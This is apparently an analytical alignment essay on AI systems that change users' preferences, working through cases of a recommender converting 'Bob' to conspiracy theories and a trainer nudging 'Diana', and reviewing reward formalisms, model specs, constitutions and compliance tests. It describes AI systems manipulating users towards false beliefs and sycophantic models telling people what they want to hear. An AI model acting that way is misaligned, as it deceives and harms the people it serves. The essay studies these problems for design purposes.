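|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody yet | −100 | 100 | 100 | Show conspiracies |
| Bob as he is now | −171 | 100 | 29 | Leave alone |
| Bob the believer | −171 | 101 | 31 | Show conspiracies |
| Bob as he is now | −173 | 101 | 29 | Leave alone |
| Bob the believer | −173 | 102 | 31 | Show conspiracies |

Developers could end the escalation by capping the numbers, say at −100 and 100. Each self would report 100 for the action it wants and −100 for the other. Leaving Bob alone would give a total reward of 100H, and influencing him would give 100(H − 2), so he would not be influenced over any horizon. But Diana would never get a nudge either, nor would anyone else whose earlier self objected even slightly.

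The regress rules out choosing the numbers to fit the verdict. Anyone who lowers Bob's number to get the verdict they want, but won't make the same kind of adjustment for the believer, has already decided whose evaluation should count. Honest, comparable numbers may still be possible, because people don't usually bargain with their future selves as they do in the regress, and Bob's horror may be worse than −100.

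### Preferences about one's own preferences

Perhaps the developers asked the wrong question. They asked each self to rate being left alone and being influenced, but they could also have asked about its *meta-preferences*, which are preferences about what preferences to have. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that their formalism can express meta-preferences only indirectly, and suggest letting reward functions evaluate the change from one cognitive state to another.

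This might well separate the two cases. Tired Diana doesn't want a nudge, but she may wish she enjoyed exercise. Bob as he is now doesn't wish he enjoyed conspiracy theories. A system that influenced people only when both selves welcomed the change in preferences would nudge this Diana and leave Bob alone. The developers would also have learned everything they needed by asking, as they should according to the incompleteness reply.

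If the developers treat Bob's dread of conversion as one more penalty on the step that converts him, real-time reward will outweigh it over a long enough horizon. To protect Bob reliably, they have to treat his meta-preference as a limit on what the system may do.

A system can also change meta-preferences. Before showing Bob any conspiracy theories, it might persuade him that a free thinker should want to question everything. Developers would then need to know whether he wanted *that* change, and so on. According to Carroll and colleagues, the economist David George answers this regress by arguing that most changes affect only first-order preferences, such as whether someone wants a cigarette. Even when second-order preferences change, we can still judge whether a person is better off as long as the two kinds don't change at the same time.

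George's answer works for Diana, who may still want to be fit however tired she gets, but it works badly for Bob, because people who come to believe in a conspiracy are often glad they did. A meta-preference can also come from bad influence. Someone raised to be ashamed of a harmless desire may sincerely wish to lose it, and a system that helped them do so might complete the harm their upbringing began.

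### Parfit, Paul and Pettigrew

Philosophers have long discussed how to make choices that change the person making them. Carroll and colleagues relate their problem to several of these accounts.

Derek Parfit argued in 1982 that we can't in practice evaluate a life from outside time, because anyone who evaluates it does so at a particular moment. His *Reasons and Persons* (1984) discusses the *present-aim theory*, on which people should act on their current aims and give no special weight to aims they will have later. Carroll and colleagues see this as roughly equivalent to initial reward. On this theory, Bob should avoid conspiracy theories and tired Diana should refuse the nudge, but a believer should keep watching.

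Parfit also discusses the *self-interest theory*, according to which people should do what will be best for them in the long run, whatever they want now. This theory can distinguish the cases if false beliefs are bad for Bob and exercise is good for Diana. But as Carroll and colleagues point out, "best in the long run" is too vague to use as an objective. The two Bobs would also disagree about how to make it precise.

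In another case, which Carroll and colleagues adapt from Parfit, a man called Derek wants above all to be a poet, even if it makes him unhappy. An AI assistant could motivate him to become one, but he would then dislike the life and give it a reward of −10 at every step. An assistant that maximized his initial reward would push him into poetry and keep him there, which Carroll and colleagues judge undesirable. If they are right, an earlier self's approval is not enough to justify influence, and its objection may not be enough to rule influence out either.

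L. A. Paul's *Transformative Experience* (2014) discusses experiences that people can't fully imagine beforehand and that change what they care about. Carroll and colleagues take Paul to argue that there is no rational basis for decisions that change the self. Bob's conversion could be such an experience. He may have no idea what it is like to find hidden plots everywhere, and he would judge the result by new standards. Diana has been tired and energised many times, so she can compare the two states from memory. This difference affects how well each of them can make an informed choice, but it doesn't determine what a system should do when the person can't make one.

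Richard Pettigrew is more optimistic. In *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), he proposes that people decide by taking a weighted average of their different selves' utilities. The arithmetic is the same as for developers who are unsure which reward function is correct. Over three steps, Bob should avoid the material if his present self gets more than about 65% of the weight. But the weights mean little unless the selves' utilities are comparable. If we multiply the believer's numbers by ten, the threshold rises to about 95%.

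Pettigrew distinguishes a self's *local* utility, which reflects what that self values at the time, from its *global* utility, which also gives weight to other selves. Under his test, people should approve of a nudge both before and after it, judging by their global utility. Suppose tired Diana gives 60% of the weight to her energised self. For a single step, her global utility is −56 for being left alone and 20 for the nudge, so she approves of the nudge even though her local utility is higher for being left alone. If Bob gives the believer only 10%, his global utility is −1 for being left alone and −80 for seeing conspiracy theories. The test then permits Diana's nudge and rules out showing Bob conspiracy theories. The only new information it needs is the weights, which the developers could ask for.

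This is a promising way to fill in the missing information, but it has three weaknesses:

- **Plans may not last.** If each self gives itself 80% of the weight, Bob will plan never to see the material, even if he somehow becomes a believer. Once he is a believer, the new weights will tell him to keep watching. Carroll and colleagues raise this problem for weights that people reassess at each decision.
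- **The weights may count something twice.** Carroll and colleagues also doubt that weights and utilities are separable. Bob's −100 may already reflect how little he cares about the happiness of a future believer.
- **People can choose bad weights.** An addict may give no weight to the person he would be after recovery, and a recruit to a cult may give no weight to the person she was before. To correct them, someone must judge which selves deserve to count.

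Bob probably gives the believer so little weight because of how he would become one. He might give much more weight to a future self who had changed his mind after years of careful research.

### Which changes are legitimate?

Nora Ammann's *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment* centers on this question. It argues that people's values can change, that some changes are legitimate and others are not, and that AI systems increasingly affect how values develop. These systems should therefore neither cause illegitimate changes nor prevent legitimate ones. Reward lock-in would violate the second requirement because the system would stop Bob from changing his mind even for good reasons.

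For Ammann, legitimacy depends on how a change comes about, not on whether the new values are good. This avoids judging the believer's values by Bob's standards, or Bob's by the believer's. Ammann gives the example of people who come to love jazz. Daniel suspects he is missing something, so he goes to concerts and listens closely until he enjoys the music. Elsa joins a cult that reveres jazz and uses drugs and psychological pressure to make its members love it. Both end up with the same harmless taste, but only Elsa's change seems objectionable.

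Ammann suggests that the main difference is self-determination, meaning how far people direct the process themselves and whether they can slow it down, stop it or change its course. Diana has a fair amount of self-determination if she signed up for the trainer and can ignore its nudges. Bob has little if he has asked the system not to show him conspiracy theories and it shows them anyway.

Small changes to the stories make the answer less clear. Ammann's third jazz lover, Finley, has no particular interest in jazz until a recommender system shows Finley a stream of jazz videos. Finley could stop watching but never chose to begin, and the company that built the system may profit from compulsive viewing. Ammann places this case between Daniel's and Elsa's. If Bob had never objected to conspiracy theories and just watched whatever the system showed him next, his case would resemble Finley's,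 except that the videos would mislead him. Self-determination therefore can't be the whole test, as Ammann accepts. Children, for example, don't direct most of their own education, yet much of the change it produces seems legitimate.

### Limiting how a system may change a person

*Constructive Alignment* turns ideas like these into conditions on an AI system. The system tries to improve a person's well-being, which it can only estimate, but it may use only policies that satisfy five constraints. The paper calls the constraints "meta-preferences", though designers set them and need not elicit them from the person:

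1. **Inner coherence:** the system should not create too much conflict between someone's immediate wants, practical goals, identity and deeper values.
2. **Reflective endorsement:** at the end, the person should not strongly wish that things had gone differently.
3. **Bounded influence:** the system may shift preferences only so far, and only so fast, compared with a baseline policy.
4. **Epistemic integrity:** factual errors in the beliefs that shape someone's preferences should not be expected to grow.
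5. **Empowerment under uncertainty:** when someone's preferences are unclear, conflicting or unstable, the system should keep their future options open.

Reflective endorsement does not protect Bob, although it seems the condition most likely to, because it measures dissatisfaction by the preferences he has at the end. If the system shows him conspiracy theories three times, he ends up a believer who thinks nothing could have gone better, so his dissatisfaction is 0. If it leaves him alone, he keeps his current preferences and is equally content, so his dissatisfaction is again 0. If it shows him the material once and then leaves him alone for two steps, his original preferences return. He then values this history at −80, compared with 30 for never having seen the material, so his dissatisfaction is 110. A strict limit on dissatisfaction would therefore allow the system to convert Bob completely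 but forbid a brief conversion from which he recovers.

Inner coherence may not help either. A committed believer's wants, friendships and values can support one another very well, perhaps better than those of someone with doubts. Diana might be less coherent, at least briefly, when the trainer reminds her of a goal she is too tired to pursue.

Bounded influence can distinguish Bob's case from Diana's if designers use different baselines. A richer measure of distance could too, since becoming a conspiracy theorist may change someone's friendships and trust in doctors for years, while a workout changes Diana's mood for an evening. But a limit on large changes also blocks large improvements. *Constructive Alignment* acknowledges that a baseline of not intervening is inadequate when a person's existing path involves addiction or violence.

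Another weakness of the proposed measure is that it compares *average* preferences under the two policies. Suppose Bob's present view counts as 0, a fanatical believer's as 1 and an equally fanatical debunker's as −1. A system that turned Bob into one or the other with equal probability would leave the average at 0, so its measured influence would be zero even though it was certain to make him a fanatic.

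The main condition, epistemic integrity, forbids the system from showing Bob false stories because they increase the errors in his beliefs. It permits the nudge, which need not mislead Diana. The paper applies this condition only to factual errors and excludes moral disagreement, which makes it easier to defend but leaves a gap. Elsa's love of jazz is not a factual mistake, so the condition would not stop a cult from producing it without lying.

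Empowerment could fill part of this gap. The empowerment condition applies to both Bob and Diana because their preferences are unstable over time. Diana can return to the couch tomorrow, but Bob may lose old friends and learn to dismiss anyone who disagrees with him. But the paper gives no formula for this condition, and designers would have to decide which options are worth preserving, since almost every choice rules some out.

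Together, the constraints can give the answers that Carroll and colleagues assumed to be right. They do so because designers have chosen a baseline, several limits and a standard for what counts as a factual error. *Constructive Alignment* describes its constraints as normative choices that are not uniquely correct.

The incompleteness reply therefore needs judgements about which ways of changing a person are legitimate, in addition to each self's evaluation of what happens. Bob's −100 and the believer's 100 are only evaluations of what happens, and they would remain so even if they were more accurate or put on a common scale.

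Developers could still ask for such judgements directly. Bob may say that he is willing to change his mind because of evidence but not because of deception. The believer may well agree, and add that evidence changed his mind. The two Bobs would then share a principle, which the developers could not learn from their rewards, but they would disagree about whether the system had followed it, so someone other than Bob would have to check the stories. In Elsa's case even the principle may be in dispute, because after a year in the cult she may sincerely believe that drugs and isolation are a good way to learn what matters.

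## What else could supply the missing information?

Developers don't have to collect every evaluation in advance. A system could ask people when it is unsure, or act only when no self would object. It could also follow the customs and professional standards people already apply to one another. Language models have made following these standards and customs much more practical, because they can read Bob's story as well as his reward table.

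### Asking when a decision is doubtful

In 2016, Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Stuart Russell and colleagues introduced a model now known as an *assistance game*. In it, a person and a machine share one reward function, but only the person knows what it is, so the machine has a reason to ask.

Suppose Diana's trainer thinks there is a 60% chance a nudge is worth 20 to her and a 40% chance it is worth −50 (these numbers are invented). Nudging her without asking is worth 0.6 × 20 − 0.4 × 50 = −8 on average, and doing nothing is worth 0. If the trainer asks first and nudges her only if she agrees, the average is 0.6 × 20 = 12, so asking is best if the annoyance of being asked is less than 12. If the trainer were 95% sure she would welcome the nudge, asking would add only 2.5 compared with nudging her without asking, so it would rarely be worth interrupting her. A system that reasons this way asks only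 the few questions whose answers matter.

The calculation assumes that Diana has one reward function, but her answer, like Bob's, depends on whether she is asked before or after being influenced. A system that asks first will leave both of them alone, while one that seeks approval afterwards will influence both. A system trained to get agreement might also learn to ask when people are likely to agree, such as just after a good workout.

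People can use timing to their advantage by giving instructions in advance, as Ulysses did when he had his sailors tie him to the mast before they reached the Sirens. On Saturday morning, when she feels energised, Diana could tell the trainer to nudge her on weeknights, whatever she says then. Bob could tell the system now never to show him conspiracy theories. If advance instructions are binding, the trainer will nudge Diana and the system won't show Bob conspiracy theories.

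But the same rule would let Bob the believer order the system to ignore any doubts he has later, and it would stop Alice from ever ordering fast food again. Developers could limit the rule, for instance by accepting only instructions that people give when rested, or by making instructions expire after a month. They would then be deciding when a person's instructions can override what that person wants at other times, and for how long.

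### Acting only where every self gains

ParetoUD avoids choosing between selves by letting each one veto any policy it considers worse than inaction. Each self compares only its own totals, so ParetoUD needs no common scale, and multiplying Bob's present numbers by ten does not change the result. Carroll and colleagues point out that the seven other objectives they compare can all select policies that some self considers worse than inaction.

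With this protection, the system may hardly ever act. Suppose each self has an independent 95% chance of accepting a helpful action. Ten selves would all accept it about 60% of the time, fifty selves about 8% of the time, and a hundred selves less than 1% of the time. Real selves agree more often than this because they belong to the same person. But a cognitive state includes moods and hunger as well as values, so a person has a great many such states.

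ParetoUD also gives a veto to selves who may never exist. A cognitive state counts as reachable if some policy could produce it, so Bob the believer has a say even if the system never converts Bob. Suppose the system could also teach Bob to check sources, which would leave his present outlook unchanged. Bob as he is now rates each lesson at 20 and being left alone at 10. The believer rates each lesson at −150 and being left alone at −100, so ParetoUD forbids the lessons. If developers removed the system's ability to show Bob conspiracy theories, and nothing else in the model could make him a believer, the believer would lose his veto and the system could teach the lessons.

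ParetoUD also builds in a normative choice by requiring every action to beat inaction. That suits Bob but works less well for Diana, since influencing people for the better may be the purpose of a trainer, a tutor or a therapy chatbot. Carroll and colleagues suggest that if developers can find no action that every self accepts, they should reconsider whether to build the system. If they go ahead, they have to accept some risk of harmful influence and decide which kinds of influence are acceptable.

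### Filling gaps with social norms

Courts regularly deal with instructions that don't cover the case at hand. If a contract for peas doesn't mention hurricanes, a judge may fill the gap with the custom of the trade or a term that reasonable parties would have agreed to. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield propose that AI researchers work on giving machines a similar ability, so that a system could connect an incomplete instruction to the law and culture around it.

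Custom would separate Diana's case from Bob's. Diana has asked for help getting fit but has said nothing about evenings when she is tired. By custom, a trainer may push a reluctant client a little but should stop at a firm no, so the system may nudge her once but not ten times. The reward table can't express that distinction. People also generally consider it wrong to trick others into false beliefs, especially those who have asked to be left alone, so the system should not show Bob the material.

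The normative choice here is which community's customs to follow. Most of Bob's neighbours may disapprove of spreading conspiracy theories, but members of an online forum may consider it a duty. Some situations also have no established custom. Customs for human trainers developed around people who see a client for an hour or two a week, not around software that can message her at any moment.

An AI system can also change the customs it consults. Carroll and colleagues suggest that a DR-MDP could describe a whole community, with the changing reward functions representing its collective preferences. If a popular assistant nudged millions of people every evening, they might come to regard constant nudging as normal. An assistant that then checked the community's norms would find that its nudging was acceptable by those norms. Final reward has the same problem when applied to one person.

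### Standards for a role

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) propose a more specific kind of norm. They argue that developers should align an AI system with standards suited to its social role, such as general-purpose assistant, rather than with anyone's preferences as such. In their view, the people with a stake in the system should negotiate and agree on those standards.

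Alice's request for fast food shows how much the assistant's role matters, even when her words and reward functions stay the same. A food-ordering app should probably just place the order. A health coach should probably first remind her what she asked for, and a coach who never did so would be a bad one.

A trainer's role also permits some encouragement, so the system may nudge Diana. For Bob, the role can separate acts that the table groups together. A history teacher may show him conspiracy theories to explain how they spread, but a news service should not present them to him as news.

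Someone must still assign the role, and a company has an interest in choosing an undemanding one. For example, it might describe a feed full of conspiracy theories as entertainment. The people negotiating the standards also have to decide who counts as affected, and leaving out people who believe the theories would be one such decision. If committed believers do take part, everyone may agree that the system should be honest and still disagree about whether the theories are true.

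Users could choose the assistant's role. In *We Need Large Language Models Optimized For Our Well-Being*, Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026) want providers to offer at least one widely accessible mode optimised for users' long-term well-being instead of their approval of the next reply. Users would have to opt in, and the assistant would have an explicit role. The researchers reason that people trust mentors, coaches and therapists partly for their willingness to say unwelcome things.

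Diana could opt in to a coach. That would give the trainer better grounds for nudging her than her approval afterwards. Bob would not knowingly opt in to deception, but the believer might opt in to a companion that promised to reveal hidden truths. Anderson and colleagues also want designers to decide over what period to measure well-being and whose interests it should represent. Choosing U(ξ) involves much the same decisions.

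### Language models that read the story

These norms and roles are of little use unless a system can recognise when they apply, and language models can. A model has learned a great deal about conspiracy theories and personal trainers, so when it reads about Bob and Diana, it can infer that the stories are probably false, that Bob may lose friends if he believes them, and that people often feel better after exercise. Nobody has to ask Bob or Diana about any of this or put it on a list. A robot could use the same background knowledge to avoid breaking a vase that its designers forgot to mention.

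This is probably the best practical answer to the objection that complete elicitation is infeasible. Carroll and colleagues are cautiously optimistic for a related reason. People have no agreed theory of how to help someone whose preferences change, yet they usually help one another in acceptable ways. AI systems might learn to make acceptable trade-offs too, even if nobody can say which trade-off is optimal.

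But a language model doesn't refute the unidentifiability argument, because that argument concerns structure alone and the model also uses the story. If we removed the story and gave the model only the reward table, with neutral labels such as "state 1" and "action X", the prompts for Bob and Diana would be identical, and the model could give them different answers only by chance.

The model can use the story to work out facts that the table omits, such as whether the system would be deceiving Bob, but it still has to judge how much those facts matter. It learned to make such judgements from text that people wrote, ratings of its answers and its developers' rules. The language model in effect supplies U(ξ), so the normative choice now depends on the training data and the people who selected it.

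That isn't necessarily a fault, because a friend who refuses to deceive Bob also learned somewhere that deception is wrong. A rule in words, such as "do not deceive people", is easier to inspect and dispute than a reward of −100, and it covers cases its author never considered. But one developer's choices can affect everyone who uses the model, and much of what the model learned was never written down as a rule.

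In a conversation, it is also usually the person's present self who describes the situation. False stories have ruined Bob the believer's judgement, but he would ask for them as "the evidence the newspapers are hiding". Tired Diana might complain that her app wouldn't leave her alone after an awful day, while energised Diana would describe the same app as the reason she finally got fit. The model can partly correct Bob's account using what it knows about the world, but it can't do this for Diana because neither of her accounts is false. A record of earlier conversations would help more with Diana, since it might show that she had asked the trainer to be persistent.

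RLHF can also push a model towards the present self's account, because it rewards answers that people like. A model might correctly infer that Bob is being misled and still give him the answer he wants to hear.

### What developers tell their models

Some developers, including OpenAI with its Model Spec, publish documents that describe how their models should behave, so part of the normative choice is open to inspection. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (2026) announced a revision on 29 October that organises the guidance around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), supporting agency means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. Care includes following relevant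 social and professional norms, so OpenAI relies partly on the kind of gap-filling that Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield describe.

*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes passages from the revised Spec about conflicts between immediate and longer-term wishes. OpenAI doesn't want a model to aim only for immediate approval. It also doesn't want a model to decide privately what someone "really" wants, which would mean "substituting its own judgment, risking paternalism or worse". The model should consider how the user might respond to relevant information or a chance to think. For example, it may point out that the user could regret sending an angry email. But it should not treat its prediction of what the user will eventually decide as a decision the user has already made.

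In Diana's case, this guidance suggests an option that the table leaves out. The trainer could remind her that she usually feels better after a workout and then accept her answer. This would take energised Diana's view into account but let tired Diana decide. People who think the trainer should keep pushing will find this too weak, and even the reminder may seem intrusive to those who think tired Diana should be left alone.

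The guidance is firmer for Bob's case. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) commits the company not to allow its models to be used for manipulation or for undermining human autonomy. Mowshowitz reports that the 2026 revision did not change the Spec's "red line" principles, which include this commitment. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* also describe a section added in October 2025 that discourages language that could contribute to isolation or emotional reliance on the assistant. An assistant that drew Bob away from his old friends would conflict with that section even if it never lied to him.

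In the version of its constitution published in January 2026, Anthropic asks its model, Claude, to influence people's beliefs only by legitimate means, such as evidence and sound argument, and not by exploiting psychological weaknesses. It also wants Claude to respect people's right to make decisions about their own lives, and to give weight to their long-term flourishing without being paternalistic. If Claude is influencing someone in a way it would not be comfortable disclosing, it should suspect that it is being manipulative.

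This disclosure test separates Bob from Diana quite well. A trainer can say, "I'm reminding you because you told me you wanted to get fit," but a system could hardly tell Bob that it was showing him false stories to win him over. The constitution also treats reliance on Claude as acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection. That condition helps less with Bob, because once he believes the stories, he may endorse everything even after long reflection. The reflective endorsement condition in *Constructive Alignment* has the same weakness.

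Terms such as "manipulation" and "paternalism" still need interpreting. *Living constitutions* (2026) contrasts Anthropic's current constitution with its 2023 one, which consisted of short, precise rules for an AI judge. Anthropic drew those rules from sources such as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and Apple's terms of service, so it could justify its choice of sources instead of each norm. The current constitution favours broad values such as wisdom and virtue and doesn't specify what they consist of. *Claude's constitution* explains that Anthropic uses such words because it expects Claude to reason with human concepts by default, given the role of human text in its training. Human writing therefore supplies much of the words' meaning.

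OpenAI met a similar difficulty when it used a model to rank answers by how well they followed the Spec. It described the Spec as "inherently underspecified" and expected the rankings to depend partly on which model did the ranking. For example, readers could differ on how to apply the Spec's statement that a model should generally fulfil requests from any point on the opinion spectrum. OpenAI added that the ranking model's earlier training on human preferences had probably influenced its interpretation. If those preferences favoured flattery, they could affect how the model interprets a rule against flattery.

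Examples can make a vague rule more precise, but only if they are difficult enough. Mowshowitz's main new criticism of the revised Spec is that in many of its new examples, several considerations already support the same answer, so they don't show the model what to do in hard cases. Bob's case is easy because deception, his explicit request and the likely harm all count against showing him the material. A useful example would be closer to Diana's, where she approves when energised but objects when tired.

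### Does a fuller description help?

If a story supplies what a reward table lacks, a longer and more careful description should produce a better reward function. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill, 2026) tested this on three simulated problems: setting pandemic lockdown rules, giving insulin to a patient and controlling automated vehicles on a highway. Each problem had two reward functions, which were used in turn as the correct answer.

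The researchers asked a language model to write a reward function in code. In some runs, they gave it only a description of the task and the available measurements. In others, they added either a realistic account of the goals or an extremely detailed one that another model had written after reading the correct reward function's code. They then compared how the new and correct reward functions ranked 500 courses of events, using a score of 1 for the same order, 0 for no relation, and −1 for the reverse order.

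The extra detail often helped little. When the goal was to minimise a patient's health risks, the average score was 0.16 with no description of the goals and 0.21 with the most detailed one. Detail did help with some goals, raising the score from 0.67 to 1.00 when the highway vehicles only had to travel as fast as possible on average.

The researchers' own method, called EARS, uses comparisons instead:

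1. One language model plays a person with a stake in the outcome and another plays a facilitator. They discuss what people might care about and agree on a short list of measurable features, such as the share of the population in a critical condition.
2. A program invents outcomes by choosing values for these features. It then selects pairs of outcomes that the remaining candidate reward functions disagree about.
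3. A labeller picks the better outcome in each pair, and the method finds weights for the features that fit these choices.

In one set of tests, the labeller was a language model that had read the same detailed account of the goals. The table gives the average scores for the insulin and highway problems:

| Goal | Model writes the reward function | Model compares outcomes (EARS) |
|---|---|---|
| Insulin: minimise health risks | 0.21 | 0.84 |
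| Insulin: reduce cost and risk of death | 0.84 | 0.95 |
| Highway: balance speed and safe distances | 0.17 | 0.20 |
| Highway: maximise average speed | 1.00 | 0.97 |

Both columns use the same text, so for the first insulin goal, the description must have contained much of the information needed. The model could use it to compare outcomes but not to write a good formula. This suggests that developers may do better to have a language model judge particular cases than write a general reward function. But comparisons didn't succeed for every goal, as the third row shows, and each score is an average of only three runs.

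The outcome labels in these experiments came from either a language model or the correct reward function, not from people. When the labels came from the reward function, EARS used 1,000 or 2,000 comparisons. At ten seconds each, 2,000 comparisons would take a person more than five hours. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also leave open whether people can sensibly compare imaginary outcomes, some of which may be physically impossible.

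The experiments also had a correct reward function in every case. A perfect method would score 1 whether researchers treated the present Bob's reward function or the believer's as correct. Better ways of turning descriptions into rewards make it easier to capture whichever evaluation the developers select, but they don't help developers decide which one to select.

### Do models respect longer-term wishes?

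A written rule protects Bob only if the model follows it. *SpecEval* (2025) tested 16 models from six developers against more than 100 statements from the developers' published guidelines. Its minimum standard was that a model should follow its developer's guidelines when judged by that developer's own models, and it still found compliance gaps of up to 20%. The tested models are now old, but developers still don't promise full compliance. Anthropic warns that Claude's behaviour may not always reflect the constitution. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026), a Chinese news report based on a Reuters story, OpenAI acknowledges that its current models do not yet fully meet the revised Spec.

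A model can also follow the rules without serving people's longer-term interests. Anderson and colleagues cite findings that models endorse questionable framings much more often than humans do, and that people readily take AI advice without their well-being improving. They also cite evidence that sycophantic models, which flatter users or agree with them too readily, make people more dependent and less inclined to help others. This resembles what happened to Alice.

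These findings concern the effects of pleasing people now, not what a model does when someone's earlier wish conflicts with a present one. Researchers could test that by giving a model the same message from tired Diana, asking it to leave her alone, after two different histories. In one, she decided by herself last month to get fit and asked the model to be persistent. In the other, she had no interest in exercise until the model's messages persuaded her to make that request. If the model behaves identically in both, it is ignoring where her earlier wish came from. For Bob, researchers could have his present self and the believer describe the same videos and see how much the model's answer depends on who describes them.

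To score such a test, the researchers would need to decide how persistent the trainer should be in each version.
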